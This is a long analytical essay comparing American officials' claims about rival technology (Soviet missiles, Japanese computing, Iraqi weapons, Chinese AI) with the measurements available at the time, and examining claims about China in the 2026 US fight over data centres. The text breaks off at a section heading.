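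Several governments and companies responded to the Japanese project. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. American computer firms pooled research in a consortium in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. Britain funded its own programme. DARPA already wanted intelligent machines for the armed forces, including a self-driving vehicle, so the Japanese project probably helped it win money for existing plans more than it inspired new ones.

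Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working parallel computers and the software to run them. But the machines could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast that few people wanted special ones for logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated a government's target as a forecast, much as Eric Schmidt did with China's 2017 plan. Their mistake was easier to excuse, because Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips and people had reason to expect a Japanese industrial plan to succeed.

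Scientists, executives and research officials raised the alarm in this case, and they wanted money for computing. President Ronald Reagan had little to do with it. The timing still fits the diversionary account better than in any of the other cases, since American unemployment reached almost 11 percent at the end of 1982.

### Iraq and the failure of open debate

Before the Iraq war, President Bush himself made the exaggerated claims, and Kaufmann shows that his administration also changed what the debate was about. Until 2002 most American experts agreed that Saddam Hussein threatened his neighbours and that American power could deter him. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be unusable, because using them would bring Iraq's destruction. By 2002 officials were describing a madman who might give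 such weapons to terrorists at any moment. That October the intelligence agencies judged him unlikely to use them in an unprovoked attack on the United States. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Kaufmann asks why the "marketplace of ideas", in which open debate is supposed to weed out false claims, did not stop this. He gives five reasons:

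- Leaders can redefine an issue. The administration turned a question about containing Iraq into one about preventing another terrorist attack.
- The executive controls the intelligence, so it could publish what helped its case and hold back the rest.
- The public gives a president more credit on foreign policy than it gives his critics, whatever the quality of their evidence.
- The press, outside experts and the opposition failed to act as a check.
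- The attacks of 11 September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

Some outside experts added to the alarm. Kenneth Pollack's book *The Threatening Storm* argued that Saddam was too reckless to deter, although Pollack had defended containment in 1999. At least ten members of Congress cited him as a reason for supporting war.

Kaufmann concludes that similar failures could happen again, because every reason except the last is a lasting feature of American politics. Ronald Krebs disagrees about the cause, and the two debated it in Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), *Selling the Market Short*. Krebs explained his view more fully in a 2007 article with Jennifer Lobasz. They argue that the administration's description of 11 September as the start of a "war on terror" was so widely accepted that leading Democrats, who had long called Saddam evil, had no respectable way to oppose removing him. On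 this view, facts were available but politicians could not use them. Kaufmann partly allows for this by counting the shock of the attacks among the causes, but he puts more weight on presidential power and admits that one case cannot settle what will happen in future.

The missile gap helps to judge between them. Eisenhower also controlled the intelligence, and as a former general he had more authority on defence than almost any president, but he still lost the argument. Presidential power therefore can't be enough to decide such debates, which favours Krebs. But control of the intelligence mattered in both cases, and it favoured alarm. Bush could declassify frightening fragments without giving away much, whereas Eisenhower would have had to reveal the U-2 to reassure people, while the Air Force's frightening numbers leaked.

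Domestic pressure explains little here. About two-thirds of Americans approved of Bush in September 2002. According to Kaufmann, his officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001 and began their public campaign only in the summer of 2002, so the policy came before the claims. The congressional elections that November could support a diversionary explanation of the campaign's timing, but not of its aim.

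### The Soviet bomb that came early

In all these examples, rivals turned out to be weaker than Americans feared, but in 1949 American intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet Union. That July they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviets tested theirs on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the probable date. The CIA repeated the forecast on 20 September, three days before President Harry Truman announced the test.

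The Soviets had saved time on the atomic bomb by copying the American design, which their spies had obtained. Some Americans had also underrated Soviet scientists. Kaplan writes that Keith Brewer, the head of Naval Intelligence, had worked on the American bomb and refused for years to believe that the Soviets had set one off. His analysts then put the Soviet supply of bomb material at about a fifth of other agencies' estimates. A few years later, the Navy came closest to the truth about Soviet missiles. It had also estimated low on the bomb, where it was wrong, so its accuracy on missiles does not show that its analysts were better.

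Researchers who collect famous exaggerations will miss cases like this. If analysts make 20 honest forecasts, and ten prove too high and ten too low, a researcher who looks up only the scares that later proved embarrassing will find the ten high ones and conclude that governments always exaggerate.

Adding the 1949 case also allows a rough comparison with domestic pressure, using Carter's misery index for each year.

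| Year and subject | Misery index | Who made the claim | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949, Soviet bomb | About 5 | Intelligence agencies, in secret | Too low |
| 1958, Soviet missiles | About 10 | Opposition senators and the Air Force | Too high |
| 1962, Soviet cybernetics | About 7 | A presidential adviser, in secret | Too high |
| 1983, Japanese computers | About 13 | Scientists, companies and research officials | Too high |
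| 2002, Iraqi weapons | About 7 | The president and his officials | Too high |

In the two worst years for the economy, people other than the president led the alarm. The president who did lead one did so in a fairly good year. But five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish a rate, and the index does not account for scandals or elections.

It is fairer to check every forecast in a series, not only the notorious ones, and the agencies' record on Soviet missiles looks different when judged this way. In September 1961, using satellite pictures, they forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose writing had lent weight to the original scare, reviewed the later forecasts in 1974 and found that they had been too low through most of the 1960s, as the Soviets kept building after the Americans expected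 them to stop.

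## American official claims about Chinese AI, set against measurements

American analysts had to wait for satellites before they could count Soviet missiles. Chinese AI is easier to inspect because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their best models. Anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models.

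### How analysts measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since then, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Analysts convert a difference in scores into months by finding an older American model that the Chinese one has matched. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Washington when it came out on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3. It beat OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months old and has 136.6 points in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, but not o1, which was five weeks old and has 142.7. One could therefore put R1 anywhere from one to four months behind.

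Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It first estimated that the best open models lagged by an average of three months. For the period since January 2026, it puts the average lag at four months, or 8 points on the index. These figures are only a rough guide to China, since OpenAI has also published open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

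Points and months can also give different impressions of the same gap, and an official could honestly describe it as four months or eight. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models using a method adapted from one that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then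 rescales them so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success.

On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

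DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that were not public, so developers could not have trained on the questions. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests but lost on the two non-public tests, scoring 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 in software engineering and 46 percent to 63 in abstract reasoning.

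In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of these open models was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but in simulated attacks on whole computer networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

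Other tests give very different answers:

- Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, on a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5. K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts at another hacking test, and the leading American models did so in 20 on average.
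- In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at just 3 percent, as The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports. He was comparing scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a test called LiveBench. Scores bunch together near the top of a scale, and the Chinese model lost about 14 percent more of the available points than the American one.
- That November the Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and asked seven models to find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, two Chinese models matched or beat all the American ones, but the firm had tested none of Anthropic's.
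- Artificial Analysis, another company that ranks models, gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47 in the same month. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that the company had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap between American and Chinese AI in late 2026 at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. That is close to Epoch's long-run average. Most careful estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months, so a claim within that range is hard to call an overstatement.

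None of these measurements covers classified military systems. CAISI compares only models that companies have released, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. A system that tracks submarines or picks targets is trained on secret sensor data, and its value depends on the ships, crews and radios around it.

### Ten claims from 2021 to 2026

The table sets ten well-known claims by American officials, advisers and former officials against the best measure available when they made them.

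| Date and speaker | Claim | Kind of claim | Best measure at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021, National Security Commission on AI | China is a peer in many areas and could take the lead within a decade | Present capability and forecast | No common scale yet | Cannot tell |
| October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, former Air Force software chief | The US has as good as lost already | Forecast told as fact | The commission's view that the US still led | Over |
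| November 2024, Jacob Helberg, congressional adviser on China | China is racing towards human-level AI | Intent | No evidence in his own commission's report | Over, on the evidence offered |
| January 2025, President Trump | DeepSeek is a wake-up call | Mostly exhortation | One to four months behind, on Epoch AI's scores | In line |
| June 2025, David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Chinese models are three to six months behind | Present capability | Five to eight months, on Epoch AI's scores | High, but within the uncertainty |
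| June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce Department | Huawei will make at most 200,000 AI chips this year | Resources | Some outside estimates several times higher | Probably under |
| September 2025, Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | DeepSeek is trailing far behind | Present capability | Far behind in hacking, level in general knowledge, according to CAISI | In line for DeepSeek, under for China |
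| June 2026, Sacks, by then out of office | The US is six to nine months ahead | Present capability | Eight months, according to CAISI | In line |
| September 2026, President Trump | The US leads every country "by a lot" | Present capability | About six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours | Right about who leads, too vague on size |
| November 2026, House Homeland Security Committee | Chinese open models have "near-frontier performance" | Present capability | 47 points to 65, as Tom's Hardware reports | Slightly over |

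All the claims about models that outsiders could test fall within or near the measured range. The two clearest overstatements concern the future and a government's intentions, which the public had little means of checking. We would expect this pattern under both the diversionary and the rational-voter accounts, so it does not favour either. The ten claims were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot show how often officials exaggerate.

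Eric Schmidt, who had mistaken China's 2017 plan for a forecast, chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Its final report warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change. That warning was more careful than Schmidt's own remarks, though nobody can check it before 2031.

Chaillan went much further seven months later. He had just resigned as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force in protest at the Pentagon's slowness. He told the *Financial Times* that the US had no real chance of competing with China in 15 to 20 years and that the matter was already settled. Like Schmidt in 2017, he wanted to press Washington into acting. He named no test or system to support such certainty.

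### The 2024 commission report

Helberg sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China. In November 2024 the commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people. Alongside the recommendation, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

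Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, searched the commission's report for the evidence. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the US race to develop it. Elsewhere, it describes China's AI aims as developing the industry and protecting it from American restrictions. The Reuters story, which had far more readers than the report, presented Helberg's claim unchallenged.

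The report also has technical errors. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model when it is a company. Its definition of AGI is inconsistent within a single sentence, first requiring systems to be as good as people or better, then requiring them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These mistakes suggest that few people with technical knowledge checked the text, though they have no direct bearing on what China intends. The apparent lack of checking matters because the recommendation would have committed the United States to a wartime effort.

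Obsolete's own case about China is uneven. It notes that China's 2017 national plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, only slightly above market analysts' forecasts. But a 2017 revenue target is weak evidence of China's ambitions in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed what governments thought possible. Obsolete's better evidence is a second-hand account of visits to Shanghai and Beijing by Steve Hsu, a scientist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West. He found no interest in an AGI race. The people he met expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then profit from applying it cheaply.

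Helberg's sentence is hard to judge because "China" can mean the government or its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said publicly that year that his company's goal was AGI, and the release of R1 two months after Helberg's statement showed that DeepSeek was a serious competitor. A claim that some Chinese companies were racing towards AGI would have been defensible. But the Manhattan Project analogy implied a state programme, and the commission offered no evidence of one.

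### DeepSeek and the claims that followed

DeepSeek's R1 set off the largest public scare so far. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. According to 80,000 Hours, many people concluded that China had caught up. Trump, a week into his second term, was milder than much of the commentary, telling Republican legislators that R1 should be a wake-up call for American industry. Sacks wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety. The measurements support his claim about competition but are not evidence about whether Trump was right to cancel the order.

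Eight months later, Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" when he introduced CAISI's first evaluation of the company, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of the results support him. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, solved 40 percent of one set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On a broad test of academic knowledge, however, V3.1 scored 89.0 and GPT-5 scored 89.8.

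The evaluation covered only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. On Epoch AI's index, a model that Alibaba had released that July scored 145.3, nearly 7 points above V3.1, or about half a year of progress. Lutnick's description of DeepSeek was fair, but anyone who applied it to Chinese AI as a whole would have underestimated China. CAISI and Epoch disagree about the size of such gaps. In December CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release but called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, while Epoch scored it 6.5 points higher than V3.1.

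Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* quotes Trump as writing on 14 September 2026 that people were attacking data centres only because the United States led every other country "by a lot". He gave no figure for the lead. A six-month lead could count as "a lot" in AI, but LiveBench does not show a large gap.

Between January 2025 and September 2026, Trump went from warning about a Chinese model to boasting about a large lead. The incumbent's dilemma predicts such a shift. But the measured gap also grew, from at most four months to about six and a half months, so a president who followed only the evidence would also have changed his tone.

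### Ambitions, resources and examples

Officials rarely rest a claim about China on test scores alone. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that many beliefs about China's advantage come from three mistakes: treating a stated ambition as an achievement, a resource as a useful capability, and a few examples as the whole picture. Schmidt's reading of the 2017 plan is an example of the first. Qian finds the other two in common arguments about skilled people, electricity and data.

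On talent, Americans point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian responds that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American laboratories do and are short of the chips researchers need to test ideas.

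A count of people who were already in the United States in 2019 is a good answer to the examples but not to the wider concern behind them, because it leaves out people who have finished their degrees since then and never left China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that a growing share of them stay there to work.

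Electricity is the clearest case of a resource that people mistake for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is useful for AI only if there are chips to run. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has an estimated 16 times China's computing power for AI. Extra electricity helps China run less efficient chips, as Qian accepts, but it cannot replace missing chips. She also notes that China produces less electricity per person than the United States, but this is a weaker point because a data centre needs spare capacity on the local grid, regardless of how much the average household uses.

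The argument that China has a data advantage rests on its surveillance system and huge number of internet users. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text (pre-training), then refine it with specialised material and practice tasks (post-training). Street-camera records are of little use for either stage. American and Chinese laboratories pre-train on much the same mostly Western text, because only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese and the big Chinese platforms do not share what their users write. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from 5 to 55 percent.

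Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This makes official claims harder to test, because officials who never say what lead would satisfy them can describe any measured gap as dangerously small, and better measurement will not change their minds. She attributes the attitude to anxiety but offers no direct evidence. Officials with a budget to defend or a bill to pass would also have reason to avoid naming a number. Qian has her own stake in the argument, since she wants to stop people from using China as a reason not to slow AI down.

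### What the measurements miss

Some critics accept the benchmarks but deny that they settle how the two countries compare, partly because of diffusion, meaning how widely people and companies use the technology. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a similar case in a joint report with another committee, finding that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The chairmen compare these models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress.

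The evidence on price has changed quickly in China's favour. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

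Evidence on use is patchier. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out, but in its first month people downloaded it a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open model. An official who says that Chinese models are winning customers may well be right, but needs figures like these to show it. The committee's case doesn't require the capability claim of "near-frontier performance", because a customer who wants a cheap model to summarise documents does not care whether it is seven months behind.

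Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good unreleased models and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Outsiders cannot refute this possibility. In 1960 the U.S. Air Force likewise claimed there were Soviet missiles in areas that no one had photographed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* observes that much of the disagreement is about future surprises rather than what Chinese models can do now.

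One reason to doubt that China has a large secret lead is that training a model well ahead of the public frontier takes a great many chips, and China is short of them. Another is that American laboratories also hold models back. In June 2026, when Stamos spoke, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its strongest models, so a comparison of released models could understate the American lead as easily as the Chinese threat. But the chip shortage does not prove that China has no such lead. DeepSeek became famous for doing more with fewer chips than expected, and a country's resources, whether scarce or plentiful, can be a misleading guide to its capabilities.

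The last reply concerns how fast armed forces adopt AI. Suppose the best American models are seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the US military takes 36 months to put a new model into service and the Chinese military takes 24. American units would then have models that were 36 months old. Chinese units would have models equivalent to American ones from 31 months ago (the 24-month delay plus the seven-month gap). The Chinese military's models would therefore be five months ahead, even though China's newest models were behind.

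Those delays are invented, and no public source measures the real ones. The closest evidence is a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which the Chinese website 虎嗅网 translated as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). It says Chinese models are three to 12 months behind American ones, and within five to ten percentage points of the leading American models on a difficult programming test. It judges the Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but says their energy use and slow responses have kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely. On this evidence, an official can fairly warn that the Chinese military could soon make use of AI, but claiming that it already has the advantage would be an overstatement.

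### Estimates that suit a policy

Two officials in the same administration gave very different impressions of China in June 2025. Sacks favoured letting American companies sell more chips abroad, arguing that Huawei would otherwise take their customers, and described China as only three to six months behind. Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on chip exports, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year, which suggested that the limits were working. Some outside analysts reached much higher figures by counting a stock of chip parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Huawei through intermediaries.

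Both statements could be sincere, since one concerns models and the other chips. Officials may also form their beliefs before they choose their policies. An official who thinks Huawei is weak has good reason to support export limits, while one who thinks it is strong has reason to doubt them.

Commentators on export controls choose among the measurements in the same way. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence used the 3 percent gap on LiveBench to question whether the controls were of any use. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Neither gap is enough to judge whether the controls work, because that depends on how far behind China would be without them. A steady gap of seven months means the policy has succeeded if Chinese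 laboratories would otherwise have caught up by now, but it means the controls have achieved nothing if the gap would have been seven months anyway.

Claims about copying also support calls for penalties. The House committee finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and it recommends penalties for this. The finding lets officials present Chinese models as a serious danger and Chinese laboratories as unimpressive. Several of the laboratories deny the charge. Even if it is true, it is no reason to lower an estimate of what the models can do, because it only explains how they became good.

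Trump's claim of a large lead helped his case for data centres, which most Americans opposed in polls and which had become an issue in that November's congressional elections. Two weeks earlier, he had said that China was delighted by the opposition, according to The Straits Times' *China ‘could not be happier’* (2026). Together, the two remarks imply that protesters could cause the US to lose its lead.

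Official measurement can resist this pressure to some extent, as CAISI shows. It belongs to the department whose secretary announced that American AI "dominates", and it evaluates models under Trump's AI plan. Yet in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its American equivalent, and it reran one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that its set-up did not disadvantage the model. Its estimated gap of eight months for V4 Pro is longer than the five months AISI found on short hacking tasks, but AISI also found a gap of more than seven months in its simulated networks.

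A stronger sign of bias would be an estimate that changes to suit the speaker's argument when the evidence has not changed. Sacks's estimates provide a small test of this. By June 2026 he was using the race with China to argue against slowing AI down, and said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". The smaller lead he had estimated a year earlier would have made that argument stronger, but his new estimate was larger and closer to CAISI's measurement.

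## Claims about China in the American fight over AI rules, 2024 to 2026

AI had become a defining issue for many American voters by the time David Sacks was using the race with China to argue against slowing AI down. That makes 2026 a useful year for testing whether domestic trouble leads politicians to make claims about a rival. AI policy itself came under attack, pollsters tracked the discontent, and an election followed in November.

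### A year of opposition

Most of the anger was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In the spring, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building them locally, according to *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. In July, a Fox News poll found 70 percent opposed, including 60 percent of Republicans, The Straits Times reported. In August, the news site Heatmap found 75 percent opposed, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

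These pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so the figures can't show whether opposition to local projects grew. Pew Research Center repeated one question and found that the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent by September, according to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*.

The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026) reports that local objections blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. New York halted construction of the largest centres, and Republican-run Texas effectively froze new ones.

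In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, added to the pressure by calling for slower AI development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he thought this could lead AI to advance faster than people's ability to control it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. That autumn a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that three in four Americans thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm.

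In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. About three-quarters of voters told the AP Voter Poll that they opposed a new data centre in their community, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that by 20 November voters had favoured limits in 53 of 54 local ballot measures. The war with Iran had also raised the cost of living, so the election results did not reflect views on AI alone.

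### Trump's claims before the election

That summer Trump said that "other nations are trying to get us to slow down" and were paying for propaganda against data centres, according to *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* (2026) on RedState, a conservative site that supports him. On 31 August he wrote that communities that refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and that China could not believe its luck. The Straits Times notes that he did not repeat the allegation that China was stirring up the opposition.

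He went further on 14 September, just after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Republic World quotes him describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China and warning "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post that day, he said people would soon find out that the critics were "working for people" who did not have America's interests in mind, but he did not say who those people were. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social, Dropping Nine Posts About Iran* (2026) quotes this post.

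None of these posts exaggerated what Chinese AI could do. Trump said that the United States was far ahead, and his claims about China concerned what it wanted and who was helping it. He even held China up as an example, writing that President Xi Jinping had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way, then complaining that Google planned to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Trump presented other Americans as the main danger to the American lead, which is the safe position for an incumbent under the rational-voter account.

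### How much of the opposition was foreign

Others had linked opposition to data centres with China before Trump did. Earlier in 2026 Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded lobby group American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to turn Americans against data centres, and that politicians who called for more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, were "walking right into it". The Chinese news site Guancha reported that in June House Republicans cited two think-tank reports when they urged the administration to investigate whether China was inciting the opposition. Guancha called the accusation a smear.

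These speakers conflated several claims. China plausibly benefits when Americans delay data centres, because computing power is one of the main American advantages. Chinese accounts may also have posted against data centres. But neither shows that China caused the opposition.

The best-known evidence came from X, Musk's social network. In late August it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that "could manipulate" the debate over AI and energy. If each of the 200 had persuaded 10,000 different American adults, the total would have been two million people, less than 1 percent of adults.

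OpenAI had also published a report in June on accounts likely based in China. Both companies are well placed to detect false accounts, but they also have an interest in how the public explains the opposition. OpenAI needs data centres, and X belongs to the same business group as Musk's AI company.

Vice President JD Vance gave a simpler explanation on the day of Trump's August post, saying that "probably 99 per cent" of the backlash came from places where a data centre meant higher electricity bills. He was campaigning in Michigan, where local objections had stopped several projects, which gave him a reason to sound sympathetic. But the polls fit his explanation better than Trump's, because a foreign campaign would not easily explain why most Republicans agreed with most Democrats. Foreign propagandists also tend to pick up existing quarrels, so their presence in a debate is weak evidence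 that they started it.

### After the midterms

If domestic trouble leads governments to make claims about a rival, such claims should have increased after the defeat in November. Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, quotes a post about AI that Trump wrote two days after the vote. Trump called data centres "GOLD" and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches they brought. He did not mention China. When share prices fell that week, he blamed the Democrats and their voters.

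At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said, much as he had in September, that the United States was ahead in what he calls "super intelligence" but could fall behind if the backlash slowed construction. According to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026), he also claimed a ten-year lead over China in chipmaking and said that Xi had adopted his term for AI. The ten-year figure refers to chips, so it does not contradict estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind.

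Trump now also threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad, saying that China "will take all of them". The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) describes a real problem that may lie behind this claim. Chinese laboratories can use data centres in other countries that contain chips the United States will not let them buy. But four days earlier the Commerce Department had begun requiring licences for chips bound for such places. IBTimes UK adds that Trump offered no evidence that a general ban would keep advanced computing from China.

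In August he had warned communities that they would be poor, but now he told them to bargain with the companies for lower bills and direct payments because the companies "have plenty of money."

Some businesspeople now made the argument he had made before the election. Sunnucks's *Advantage China?* quotes the head of an AI recycling company as saying that every month of American delay was a relative gain for China. Another executive said it was too early to treat the election as a Chinese victory, because China still needed computing hardware, electricity, capital and customers.

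### Was it a diversion?

Common Dreams gives the critics' version of the diversionary account, calling the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" that company heads and White House officials use to justify an unpopular AI programme. Part of its evidence is that Trump and Xi discussed AI only briefly when they met in September, although the race was supposed to decide the fate of civilisation. But rivals often avoid the subjects on which they have most to lose, so a brief discussion is weak evidence that the rivalry is false.

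The critics' charge also differs from diversion, because Trump was using China to defend an unpopular policy. A leader who wants to divert attention changes the subject, but Trump's posts drew more attention to data centres, on which most voters disagreed with him. He mostly blamed his other troubles on domestic opponents. He blamed the previous administration for inflation and the Democrats for the fall in share prices, and did not use China as a general distraction from either.

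His dealings with China also fit the diversionary account poorly. He hosted Xi in September, travelled to Shenzhen for a summit in November, and presented the meeting as a triumph. A president who wanted to unite voters against a dangerous enemy would have had little reason to advertise his good relations with its leader.

Race framing is also much older than the backlash. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national plan. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", before data centres became a national election issue. The troubles of 2026 can't explain framing that was already common in 2017 and 2025, although they could have made it more frequent.

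A researcher could measure that, but would have to account for how often Trump posts about AI. Suppose he posts about AI four times in a quiet month and mentions China once, then posts 20 times in a month of protests and mentions China in five of them. His mentions of China have risen fivefold, but their share of his AI posts is still a quarter. A rising share would support the diversionary account, as would more mentions of Chinese AI in months when his main trouble was something else, such as petrol prices.

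The dated posts suggest that pressure affected when Trump spoke about China more than what he said. His claims in August and September followed setbacks for AI policy, but he made no stronger claim after the largest setback, the election. These are only a handful of statements, and the Shenzhen summit may have given him a reason to be polite in November.

Trump also had reasons unrelated to China to defend data centres. The AI boom had supported economic growth, and share prices depended on it. The New Republic reports that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects.

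Voters seem to have resisted the argument that opposing local data centres helps China. After months of such claims, about three-quarters of voters in the November exit poll opposed local data centres. That fits the rational-voter account, but it is weak evidence, because nobody knows how high opposition would have been without the claims. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 experiment, an official's call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect.

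### What companies said and what they wanted

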